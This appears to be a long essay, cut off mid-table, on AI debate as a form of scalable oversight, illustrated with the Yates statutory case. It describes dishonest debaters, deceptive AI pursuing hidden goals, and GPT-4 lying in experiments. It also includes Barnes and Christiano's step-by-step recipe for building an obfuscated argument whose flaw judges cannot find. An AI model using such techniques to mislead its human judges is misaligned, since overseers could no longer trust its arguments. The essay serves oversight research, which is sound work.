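1. The Court said that a heading cannot limit the plain meaning of a text.
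2. The Court said that judges may never use headings.
3. "Tangible object" has a plain meaning, so the heading of Section 1519 does not matter.

Statement 1 is true. Statement 2 is false, because the same passage allows judges to use a heading when it sheds light on an ambiguous word. The opponent only has to quote the next sentence, and a judge with no legal training could see the problem. The opponent can also point out omissions, such as when a debater relies on the heading and never mentions the 1947 decision.

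No such quotation can refute statement 3. The Justices disagreed about whether the phrase is plain, even after both sides had read the 1947 decision. The opponent can argue that the words around the phrase make it ambiguous, and the judge then has to decide how much those words count.

A debater could still be insincere about a weighing, for example by telling the judge that the heading counts for a lot when its best estimate is that the heading counts for little. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving hoped that interpretability tools, which examine what goes on inside an AI model, would let Bob point to what Alice was thinking. Without them, he said, Bob can always accuse Alice of bad faith, and nobody can check the accusation. With good enough tools, "lie" would have a meaning even for statement 3. But punishing insincerity would be strange in an assigned debate, where one debater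 may have to argue for a reading it rejects. A sincere debater can also be wrong about how much the heading counts.

The incentive to cite accurately is useful because invented precedents are a real danger in legal work. But as the debaters improve, the judge learns less about the reading from this incentive. If Alice misquotes a case and loses, the judge learns that she was careless or dishonest, but two strong debaters would never risk a misquotation.

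### How debate researchers treat normative questions

Statutory interpretation is partly normative, because it involves questions about what judges ought to do. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that debaters could take on normative questions such as "What should we do?", and that a good debate about that question would have to go into ethics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). His target was *reflective equilibrium*, roughly the conclusion a person would reach after thinking for a very long time, considering every counterargument and removing any inconsistencies. He said that whether debate gets there is a complicated question.

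This is close to a considered verdict, and it too may vary from person to person. Irving also said that an experiment on normative questions needs a source of truth. He suggested using the parts of a question on which people are confident. For example, two résumés that differ only in the name deserve the same rating.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI safety, pressed Irving on this in May 2025, in the comments on the online version of Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Dai worried that debaters will bring human judges questions unlike any the judges have faced before. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is very slow. Irving broadly agreed and suggested that researchers could formalize part of a subject, use human judgment to check the formal rules, and then rely on people for a smaller share of the questions.

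Dai answered that there is no quick way to become confident that a formalization is right. Several, including formal theories of how to make decisions and how to learn from evidence, looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving replied that these theories are still useful within limits, as Newton's physics is.

Dai objected that people can't say precisely where their philosophical theories hold, and that building AI on flawed theories could be disastrous, especially when there are adversaries. He added that philosophers easily accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them.

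Irving answered that people can have some sense of a theory's limits before they have a better theory. Physicists knew at what speeds and sizes they had tested Newton's theory long before they had a replacement. Similarly, AI debaters might be unable to teach us a better theory they understood, but they could still show that a question falls outside the range of the old one, and the system would then decline to answer. Dai was not convinced and replied that decision theory is in a far more confusing state than physics was.

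The canons of construction are a bit like Newton's physics in this exchange. They give the same answer in many ordinary cases, but *Yates* may lie outside their range. If so, a debate that showed this would have reached a true conclusion. But Irving's solution is for the system to decline to answer, which a research assistant can do but the Supreme Court can't easily do once it has taken the case.

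Dai's earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes the underlying difficulty. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, maybe no fixed number of rounds is enough. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output. The computer has solved the problem once it stops making changes, but an observer can never be sure that it has stopped. A court that can overrule its own precedents is much the same. Even if a considered verdict exists, it may be impossible to tell when a debate has reached it.

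The essay also divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. Dai thinks machine learning may capture the evaluating but will struggle with the other two. For example, a model trained to imitate a judge's verdicts could reproduce how she weighs headings today but miss how the next twenty cases would change her approach.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion separated questions whose true answers take a lot of computation to find from questions that have no true answer, where people have to deliberate and decide. This commenter put ethics in the second group and called the problem "totally orthogonal" to making debate work in the technical sense. That is a fair way to divide the research, and it is consistent with the safety case, which leaves out value judgments. It is harder to apply to contested readings, because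 people disagree about which group they belong to. Dworkin would say that *Yates* has a true answer that is hard to find, and Hart would say that it probably doesn't have one. Somebody has to settle that dispute before knowing whether a technical success would help.

The same problem appears when researchers try to allow for judges' mistakes. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a protocol for judges who are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. A commenter asked how anyone could measure that fraction without true answers to compare with. The reply was that more people, expertise and time will sometimes produce a better answer for comparison, and that developers could otherwise set the allowance by how much error the system can tolerate before it stops being useful. *Yates* already had the extra people, expertise and time, since nine Justices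 decided it with expert briefs and months to think.

### From truthful answers to good ones

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, disputes an argument some people make that debate would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They argue that if debate makes a model truthful, we can ask it what the right thing to do is. Michael calls this a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that debate leads to whatever conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. The bold claim is that the model will therefore answer moral questions truthfully. Michael doesn't accept this step because nobody knows how to provide the training signal for such questions.

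He describes a specification gap between what people say they want and what they actually want, and an idealization gap between what they think they want and what they would want after careful thought. He adds that people value different things, so no single debater can serve them all. Shared standards for truthfulness seem achievable to him, unlike shared values.

A statute is also an instruction from people who are not there to explain it. Congress wrote "tangible object", and the Justices had to decide how the phrase applied to a case Congress may never have considered. Textualists think judges should keep to what Congress said, while purposivists try to cross the specification gap. Dworkin's Hercules goes further and looks for the reading that puts the law in its best light, which is something like crossing the idealization gap.

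Michael proposes closing both gaps with an AI system that helps people reflect on what they want and how to say it. The test is whether they agree, looking back, that their new instruction is better. He admits that someone could be manipulated into agreeing. A statute poses a further problem because the instruction came from a legislature in 2002, whose members had various aims and can't meet now to reflect on how it should apply to fish.

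### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define ambiguity collapse as what happens when a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and bypasses the process by which people would normally argue about it. The definition covers both ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, and vague ones, which have a single meaning with a fuzzy boundary. Gur-Arieh et al. don't object to every such choice, since a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful.

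Their legal example is *Snell*, an insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT answered that such an installation can be part of landscaping and gave a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

Most critics of this practice say that the models are unreliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that there is one correct answer to find. Landscaping can mean making land look better, maintaining its plants or altering the ground, among other things. A judge would normally compare these meanings, choose one and publish reasons that others can challenge. A model's reply also reflects a choice among meanings, but it looks like a report of fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues leave open whether legal meaning is ever fully determinate,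 and add that even most textualists accept that some cases call for judgment.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of AI judges applied a rule about what benefits humanity and disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment treated the disagreement as a defect and proposed ways to reduce it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects a real range of reasonable views, and that unanimous models might be worse because unanimity would create the illusion that only one reading exists.

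Debate is an obvious remedy, since a judge who hears two opposed debaters will know that someone could read the text differently. In *Snell*, one debater would have argued that a trampoline changes the yard and the other that landscaping is about plants and soil, so Newsom would have seen that he had a choice. The transcript could also preserve the losing argument, as Kagan's dissent does.

A debate between two positions can leave out other readings that the text supports. Alito's opinion in *Yates* reached Ginsburg's result by a narrower route, but a debate over whether a fish is a "tangible object" would not distinguish his reading from hers. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also overlook the same reading. The judge has to name a winner, so a case that could reasonably go either way gets the same kind of label as an easy one. Courts also have to pick a winner, but they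 publish reasons, and later courts can limit or overrule their decisions.

The protection is weakest when developers use debate only for training and later show users just the debater's opening answer. Someone who asked whether a trampoline is landscaping would get one confident reply and never see the argument the other debater had learned to make.

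## Can a debater win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate?

An honest debater usually wins by finding a flaw in the other side's argument. Some flaws, such as a misquoted case, are easy to find. But an opponent could present a very long argument for a clearly wrong conclusion, and every step that anybody checks could turn out to be fine.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this at OpenAI while testing debate with people in place of AI systems. They call it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

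### Debates about icebergs

In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate short physics puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. They describe the rules in *Writeup*. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The judge knew less physics than either of them and had ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

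At first, the dishonest debaters got away with dodging questions. The team responded by making both sides break their arguments into explicit claims and then argue about just one of them. The dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. For example, "the displacement of the iceberg" may or may not include the air bubble, and a debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack. The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later parts of the debate and so can't adjust its answers to them. (Nobody can copy a person, so the team designed rules to imitate this.)

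In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, a problem they had no fix for. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

These experiments deliberately avoided contested readings. The team wanted questions with one clearly right answer, and they treated a question as defective if its wording left a reasonable case for another. They also added a "question-definer", a person who ruled on what the wording meant without seeing the debate, so that debaters wouldn't get stuck on definitions. In *Yates*, the whole case was about what the wording meant, and the Supreme Court had the role closest to that of a question-definer.

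### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion by splitting it into 100 subclaims that together imply it. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can feasibly work out which. Bob knows for some other reason that the conclusion is false, but the rules require him to pick a subclaim and show that it is wrong. If he picks at random, Alice wins 99% of the time.

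Repeating the debate raises Bob's chance of hitting the error only slowly. If he picks afresh each time, he needs 69 debates for an even chance of hitting it at least once, and about 300 for a 95% chance. In training, Alice would collect a reward in 99 debates out of 100, so she would learn to argue this way more often.

Now suppose Alice is honest and all 100 subclaims are true, but Bob insists there must be an error somewhere. The judge sees almost the same thing as before: a long argument, an opponent who can't say where the error is, and a subclaim that looks fine on inspection. The only difference is that the inspected subclaim is true every time instead of 99% of the time. The judge therefore can't rule against liars whose errors nobody can find without also ruling against honest debaters with long arguments.

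Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem of an argument whose flaw nobody can locate with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them would take far too long. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and also none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if her opponent, Bob, could reliably tell which, he could use that ability to factor the number.

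They consider this example artificial, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge why Alice's way of splitting up the problem is suspicious. In physics, honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike. Their recipe for a dishonest argument goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
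3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

After many repetitions, you are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily.

Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long. Two of them had around thirty claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater. One difficulty is that an expert may know an answer from long experience, which is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

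Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that people can judge, but the full argument may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explores another approach. Bob makes up a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice. This is easy with factoring, since he can multiply two primes and ask about the product. If the copy can't answer, Bob has evidence that Alice doesn't know what she claims to know. For some problems, though, nobody can feasibly make up a convincing example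 with a known answer. In law, Bob would need a question about precedent that he can answer and Alice can't, and it is hard to see where he would get one if both have read the same cases.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which first appeared in 2025. Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are off. A debate goes like this:

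1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is true.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. For example, he can say that exactly one of them is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them.
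5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for now, and this implies an answer to the main claim. If Bob's earlier probability missed that answer in the direction Alice predicted, she wins points from him in proportion to the miss. If it missed in the other direction, she loses points.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 to 5 with it.
7. When the subclaims are simple enough, the judge answers the last one. The players compare Bob's probability with the judge's answer and exchange points in the same way.

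Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Later rounds are worth more than earlier ones, so if Bob lies early and then has to return to the truth, he loses more points at that moment than he gained in all the rounds before it.

In the earlier argument with 100 subclaims and one hidden error, Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that it could be any of them, so each has a 99% chance of being true. These answers are consistent, so Alice wins nothing in step 5. She picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds that the subclaim is true and she gains 0.01 points. In the remaining case, the judge finds that it is false and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. She would do no better by saying that 99%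 is too high. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from the flawed argument, even though nobody has found the error.

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice, with the computing power she has, can't tell them apart from the truth on average. Computer scientists call this *computational indistinguishability*. If Alice could guess the location of the error better than chance, she could beat a Bob who spread his doubt evenly. The proof therefore improves Bob's estimates step by step, adjusting them whenever Alice could run a test that would expose them. A limited number of adjustments is always enough, so Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

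But nobody can carry out the adjustments, because each one requires the true answers. They only prove that a good enough Bob exists, and training would still have to find him. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to split a claim into a few parts at a time over several rounds, rather than into 100 at once. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions. Alice might still benefit from lying on a particular question, which matters more in a trial than in training.

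### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, Alice knows this, and Bob is the liar. He can give the same probabilities as before. Alice picks any subclaim, says that 99% is too low, and gains 0.01 points for certain. So an honest argument scores 0.01 and an obfuscated one scores zero on average. Training would need a great many debates to detect such a small difference.

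The difference is larger when the conclusion doesn't depend on any single subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 66 out of 99 do. To deny that most studies support the drug, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, which means giving each of them a 26% chance of being wrong on average. Alice can pick one that she knows is sound and gain about 0.26 points.

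An argument is *ρ-stable* (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, for every number ε, the chance that the conclusion flips is at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, regardless of how the errors are correlated. An argument with a small ρ is robust to errors in its subclaims.

| Argument | Failures needed to flip the conclusion | Doubt Bob must place on each supporting subclaim | ρ |
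|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 subclaims must hold | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | 26% | about 4 |

Without stability, an honest prover can lose. A good estimator can still beat false arguments on average, so the protocol fails by rejecting some true claims rather than by rewarding false ones. The prover needs only one stable argument for her conclusion, but she must be able to answer every subclaim it relies on.

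The definition is easy to get wrong. The first version of the paper used a different definition, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the current authors found and fixed.

### The instance-optimal protocol

ρ equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity that computer scientists were already studying. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would flip the conclusion if all of them changed from true to false or the reverse. Each block gets a weight, and the blocks containing any one subclaim can't have a total weight above 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have under this limit. If all 100 subclaims must hold, each one is a block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 100. If an argument has three true subclaims and needs only two of them, it takes two failures to flip the conclusion. Each subclaim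 belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so each pair can have a weight of one half, and the total is 1.5.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* to design a simpler protocol:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for the ones that matter more to the conclusion. They repeat the process with that subclaim.
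4. The judge checks the last one.

Bob only has to understand how the subclaims fit together, not whether any of them is true. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most do not, a random pick from her 66 has about a one in four chance of being a study that doesn't support it. With three rounds and ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim had 99 subclaims, a full check would cover 970,299 of them.

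This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. The protocol is also *instance-optimal*, meaning that no protocol that can only ask people for their judgments can do substantially better on any particular problem. Other protocols of this kind would therefore also have trouble with fragile arguments. When Alice claims that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, Bob has to check all 50. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to make Alice lose in that case, because people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong.

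### Is there a stable argument in *Yates*?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small for legal arguments and empirical science, but they don't test this on any legal argument.

In *Yates*, Justice Alito thought that three points, about the nouns in Section 1519, its verbs and its heading, were enough together but perhaps not individually. He did not say whether two would be enough. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of being wrong about each point. If Alito needed all three, ρ is 3 and the conclusion could be wrong up to 30% of the time. If any two would do, ρ is 1.5 and the conclusion could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

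The case as a whole had more points on both sides. Here is one way to break it down, with weights that I made up:

| Kind of point | Point | Covers fish | Excludes fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary meaning of "tangible object" | 6 | |
| Text | The nouns and verbs around it | | 4 |
| Context | The heading and neighboring sections | | 3 |
| Context | A similar phrase in the Model Penal Code | 2 | |
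| Purpose | The Senate report | 2 | |
| Purpose | The Enron scandal | | 2 |

The broad reading wins 10 to 9. But if the heading and neighboring sections deserve a weight of 4, the result is a tie, and Yates wins under the rule of lenity. Moving any other weight by one point in his favor has the same effect.

Alice, who argues for the broad reading, therefore relies on six subclaims, each that a particular weight is not even one point too generous to her. All six have to hold, so ρ is 6. That is small, but if the judge has a 10% chance of being wrong about each weight, the conclusion could be wrong up to 60% of the time. A small ρ only helps when people rarely make mistakes about the parts, and nobody knows how to measure the weight of a statutory heading that precisely.

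Other applications of the same statute are much more stable. If Yates had thrown a laptop full of catch records overboard, Justice Ginsburg's reading would have covered it because it stores information, and Justice Kagan's because it is an object. Neither the heading nor the Senate report would have mattered much. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues could be right about most legal questions but wrong about many contested ones, since people often contest a reading because the arguments are closely balanced.

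Kagan would object that *Yates* was not closely balanced. With her weights, the broad reading might win easily and survive any small change, so stability depends on whose weights we use. The protocol of Li and colleagues, like the debates about circuits, requires everyone to agree in advance on how the parts combine.

The protocol also puts the burden of proof on Alice. If both readings have only fragile arguments behind them, she loses whichever one she defends, so her loss doesn't show that the other reading is right. If a court treated her loss as a win for the other side, its choice of who plays Alice would decide the case. In a criminal case, the government is the natural choice, because the defendant then wins if the government's argument is fragile, which is close to what the rule of lenity requires. Many civil disputes have no such default for who should play Alice.

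### Long arguments from precedent and history

An AI debater could cite hundreds of old decisions to support Kagan's point that courts had always read phrases like the one in Section 1519 broadly. How dangerous this is depends on the form of the argument.

Suppose Alice says that 200 of 300 decisions read such phrases broadly, and that a majority is enough. Bob can check a modest random sample, as with the drug studies. But if she instead presents a chain of 100 decisions, each extending the one before, from an old common-law rule to Section 1519, one misreading could break the chain. Even if each link independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of holding.

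A debater could easily follow Barnes and Christiano's recipe here. Alice might say that the court in some case from 1911 would have ruled the same way if the object had contained no writing. This sounds like ordinary legal reasoning, and it is probably true if the broad reading is right. But it could easily be true if the broad reading is wrong, and checking it takes careful study of an old case. An argument about what a phrase meant to eighteenth-century readers might rest on hundreds of such judgments about letters, dictionaries and statutes. Barnes and Christiano found the problem in physics, so extending it to law is conjecture, but long arguments from precedent or history seem likely places to find it.

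Bob would also be worse off than the honest debaters in the iceberg puzzles. They knew the right answer, so they knew that the other side's argument had a flaw. When a reading is contested, Bob has no independent proof that Alice's conclusion is wrong, so he can't be sure there is a flaw to find. Alice might even have built the whole argument sincerely, by settling each doubtful case in her own favor.

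A long argument can still be checked if its steps are mechanical. Software can quickly compare 300 quotations with the original decisions. Barnes and Christiano point out that if you have the resources to check every step, you can skip the complicated debate and have both sides write out their arguments in full. The difficulty lies in checking the steps that take legal judgment.

It also matters whether anybody knows where the flaw is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for these laws didn't notice. The post suggests setting an equally skilled opponent against such a drafter. This could work because Moses knew which phrases mattered, so somebody with the same skill could have found them. Equal skill may not be enough against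 an obfuscated argument, because even its author can't locate the flaw.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

Some arguments are wrong even though every part is true. Irving and colleagues worried about how a debate could combine several lines of evidence, and suggested that one debater could summarize all of it and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works if the mistake is in one of the parts, but less well if it is in how the parts combine.

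Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is about companies that use AI agents to research whether the next AI model is safe. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the new model isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave, they could all be wrong together, so they are less reassuring than ten independent pieces of evidence would be. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Irving coauthored both this paper and the one on prover-estimator debate.

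*Yates* has the same structure. The nouns next to "tangible object", the heading, the neighboring sections and the Enron scandal all suggest that Congress was thinking about business records. Suppose that the two readings start out equally likely, and that each of these four points alone would make the narrow one twice as likely as the broad one. If the points are independent, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If all four only reflect the single fact that the drafters had Enron's files in mind, the odds are closer to 2 to 1, or 67%. All four points are accurate in both calculations, and a judge who checked any one of them would find nothing wrong. (The calculation assumes that there is a fact about what Congress meant, which not everybody would accept.)

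Prover-estimator debate partly deals with this, because Bob can say how he expects the subclaims to fail together, and the definition of stability allows for the worst possible combination of errors. But suppose that each of the 66 favorable drug studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority will flip less than 0.1% of the time. If they come in clusters, it could flip up to 39% of the time. The protocol has to guard against clusters, so it may reject an argument that would be very reliable if the errors were independent. It also gives the judge no way to tell whether the errors are independent or clustered.

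The parts may need difficult judgments too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is, which experts may disagree about. They think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. In *Yates*, the weight of the heading may be no easier to judge than the whole question.

They also consider relying on a few key pieces of evidence. This makes the evidence easier to combine, but we have to trust whoever picks the pieces. Alito's opinion has the same advantage and weakness, because its three points are easy to keep in view but he was the one who chose them.

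### Short and checkable arguments

Many legal arguments are much shorter than a chain of 100 precedents. In most civil cases in US federal courts, for example, the losing side has thirty days to appeal. Suppose the court entered its judgment on March 1 and the loser appealed on April 15. The argument that the appeal is late has three steps: the length of the deadline, the date of the judgment and the date of the appeal. A debater could not hide an error in any of them. All three have to hold, so ρ is 3, but if the judge has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong about each, the conclusion is wrong at most 0.3% of the time.

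Courts already limit the length of briefs, and they could also require an AI debater's complete argument to fit within a limit. This would make obfuscation much harder. But a reading whose best support is a long historical record might then lose to one that can be defended in a few pages.

A length limit wouldn't have settled *Yates*, though, because the opinions are short enough to read in an afternoon and neither side hid an error among many subclaims.

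## Does debate help weaker judges when answers can be checked?

When researchers know the correct answers, they can count how often the judge is right after a debate, but to tell whether debate helped, they have to compare it with an alternative. The judge could instead answer alone, question a single consultant, or read everything the debaters had read. Debate can do better than one of these alternatives and worse than another, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the experiments.

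### Six pixels of a digit

The digit game in the 2018 proposal involves no language. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, an image classifier, to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Then an honest debater and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. When the classifier chose between the two claims, it was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

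Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, which probably accounts for some of the gain. But the liar also had an advantage, because the experimenters tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. They also ran a version in which the liar never had to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge named any wrong one. Accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which is still better than with random pixels. So the judge does much better when the liar has to commit to one digit in advance.

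Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Later experiments used people and ordinary language. Many used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

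Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer to each question about a story and for a tempting wrong one, with short excerpts as evidence. Then 194 online workers judged the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. The excerpts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

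*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments help judges once somebody answers them. It added a round of counterarguments and gave judges up to five minutes with the story. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counterarguments. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the study found no evidence that debate helped.

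The result changed when researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they chose. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Debaters quoted an average of 3.5% of the story in each debate, yet the judges came fairly close to the researchers' estimated best possible score of 92.5%.

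The researchers suggest that a judge who can skim the story may learn as much from skimming as from the debaters, and so pay little attention to them. Their judges could also ask questions and prolong the debate, while Parrish and colleagues' judges could not. Since several things changed at once, the comparison doesn't prove that hiding the story made the difference.

When GPT-4, a 2023 model, replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared: judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations. It also lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

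A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used a newer version of GPT-4, had it write sixteen drafts of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judges again couldn't see the story.

| Judge | Answering alone | After consultancy | After debate |
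|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

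These gains depend on a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Human judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. Debate therefore helped largely by showing judges relevant passages that they couldn't look for themselves.

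### When nothing is hidden

Researchers hide a story from the judge as a stand-in for a harder problem, which is evaluating answers that nobody knows. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that researchers can't score such answers directly, but they can test whether help from an AI system raises a non-expert, such as a judge who hasn't read the story, to the level of an expert. But an AI system might outperform its judge because it reasons better. The judge could then have all the same information and still be unable to follow the argument, even with a well-chosen quotation.

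*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested both situations on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six covered areas such as mathematics, science and logic, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were more capable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. When an article was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone. But judges who were given the article did best.

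When nothing was hidden, debate gave judges little or no gain over answering alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

A win over assigned consultancy can therefore mean little, because the judge may be unable to tell when the consultant is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, an AI system was just as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

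A consultant that chooses its own answer is a fairer comparison. On the text questions with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught its wrong choices much more often but also rejected more of its right ones. Because it was usually right, believing it worked about as well overall as judging a debate, and better for the weaker judges. The case for debate is stronger when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

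### What a critic has to offer

By 2026, researchers could test debate with much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports experiments on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Each puzzle requires a model to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. One model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither condition hides information from the judge or requires a model to defend an answer it rejects.

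The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing correct solutions and a score for recognizing incorrect ones. They didn't use plain accuracy because it rewards judges who approve everything. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 is useless but still right 70% of the time. That judge's macro-F1 is about 41 out of 100.

Debate helped with three of the five pairs of models tested. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself.

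| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
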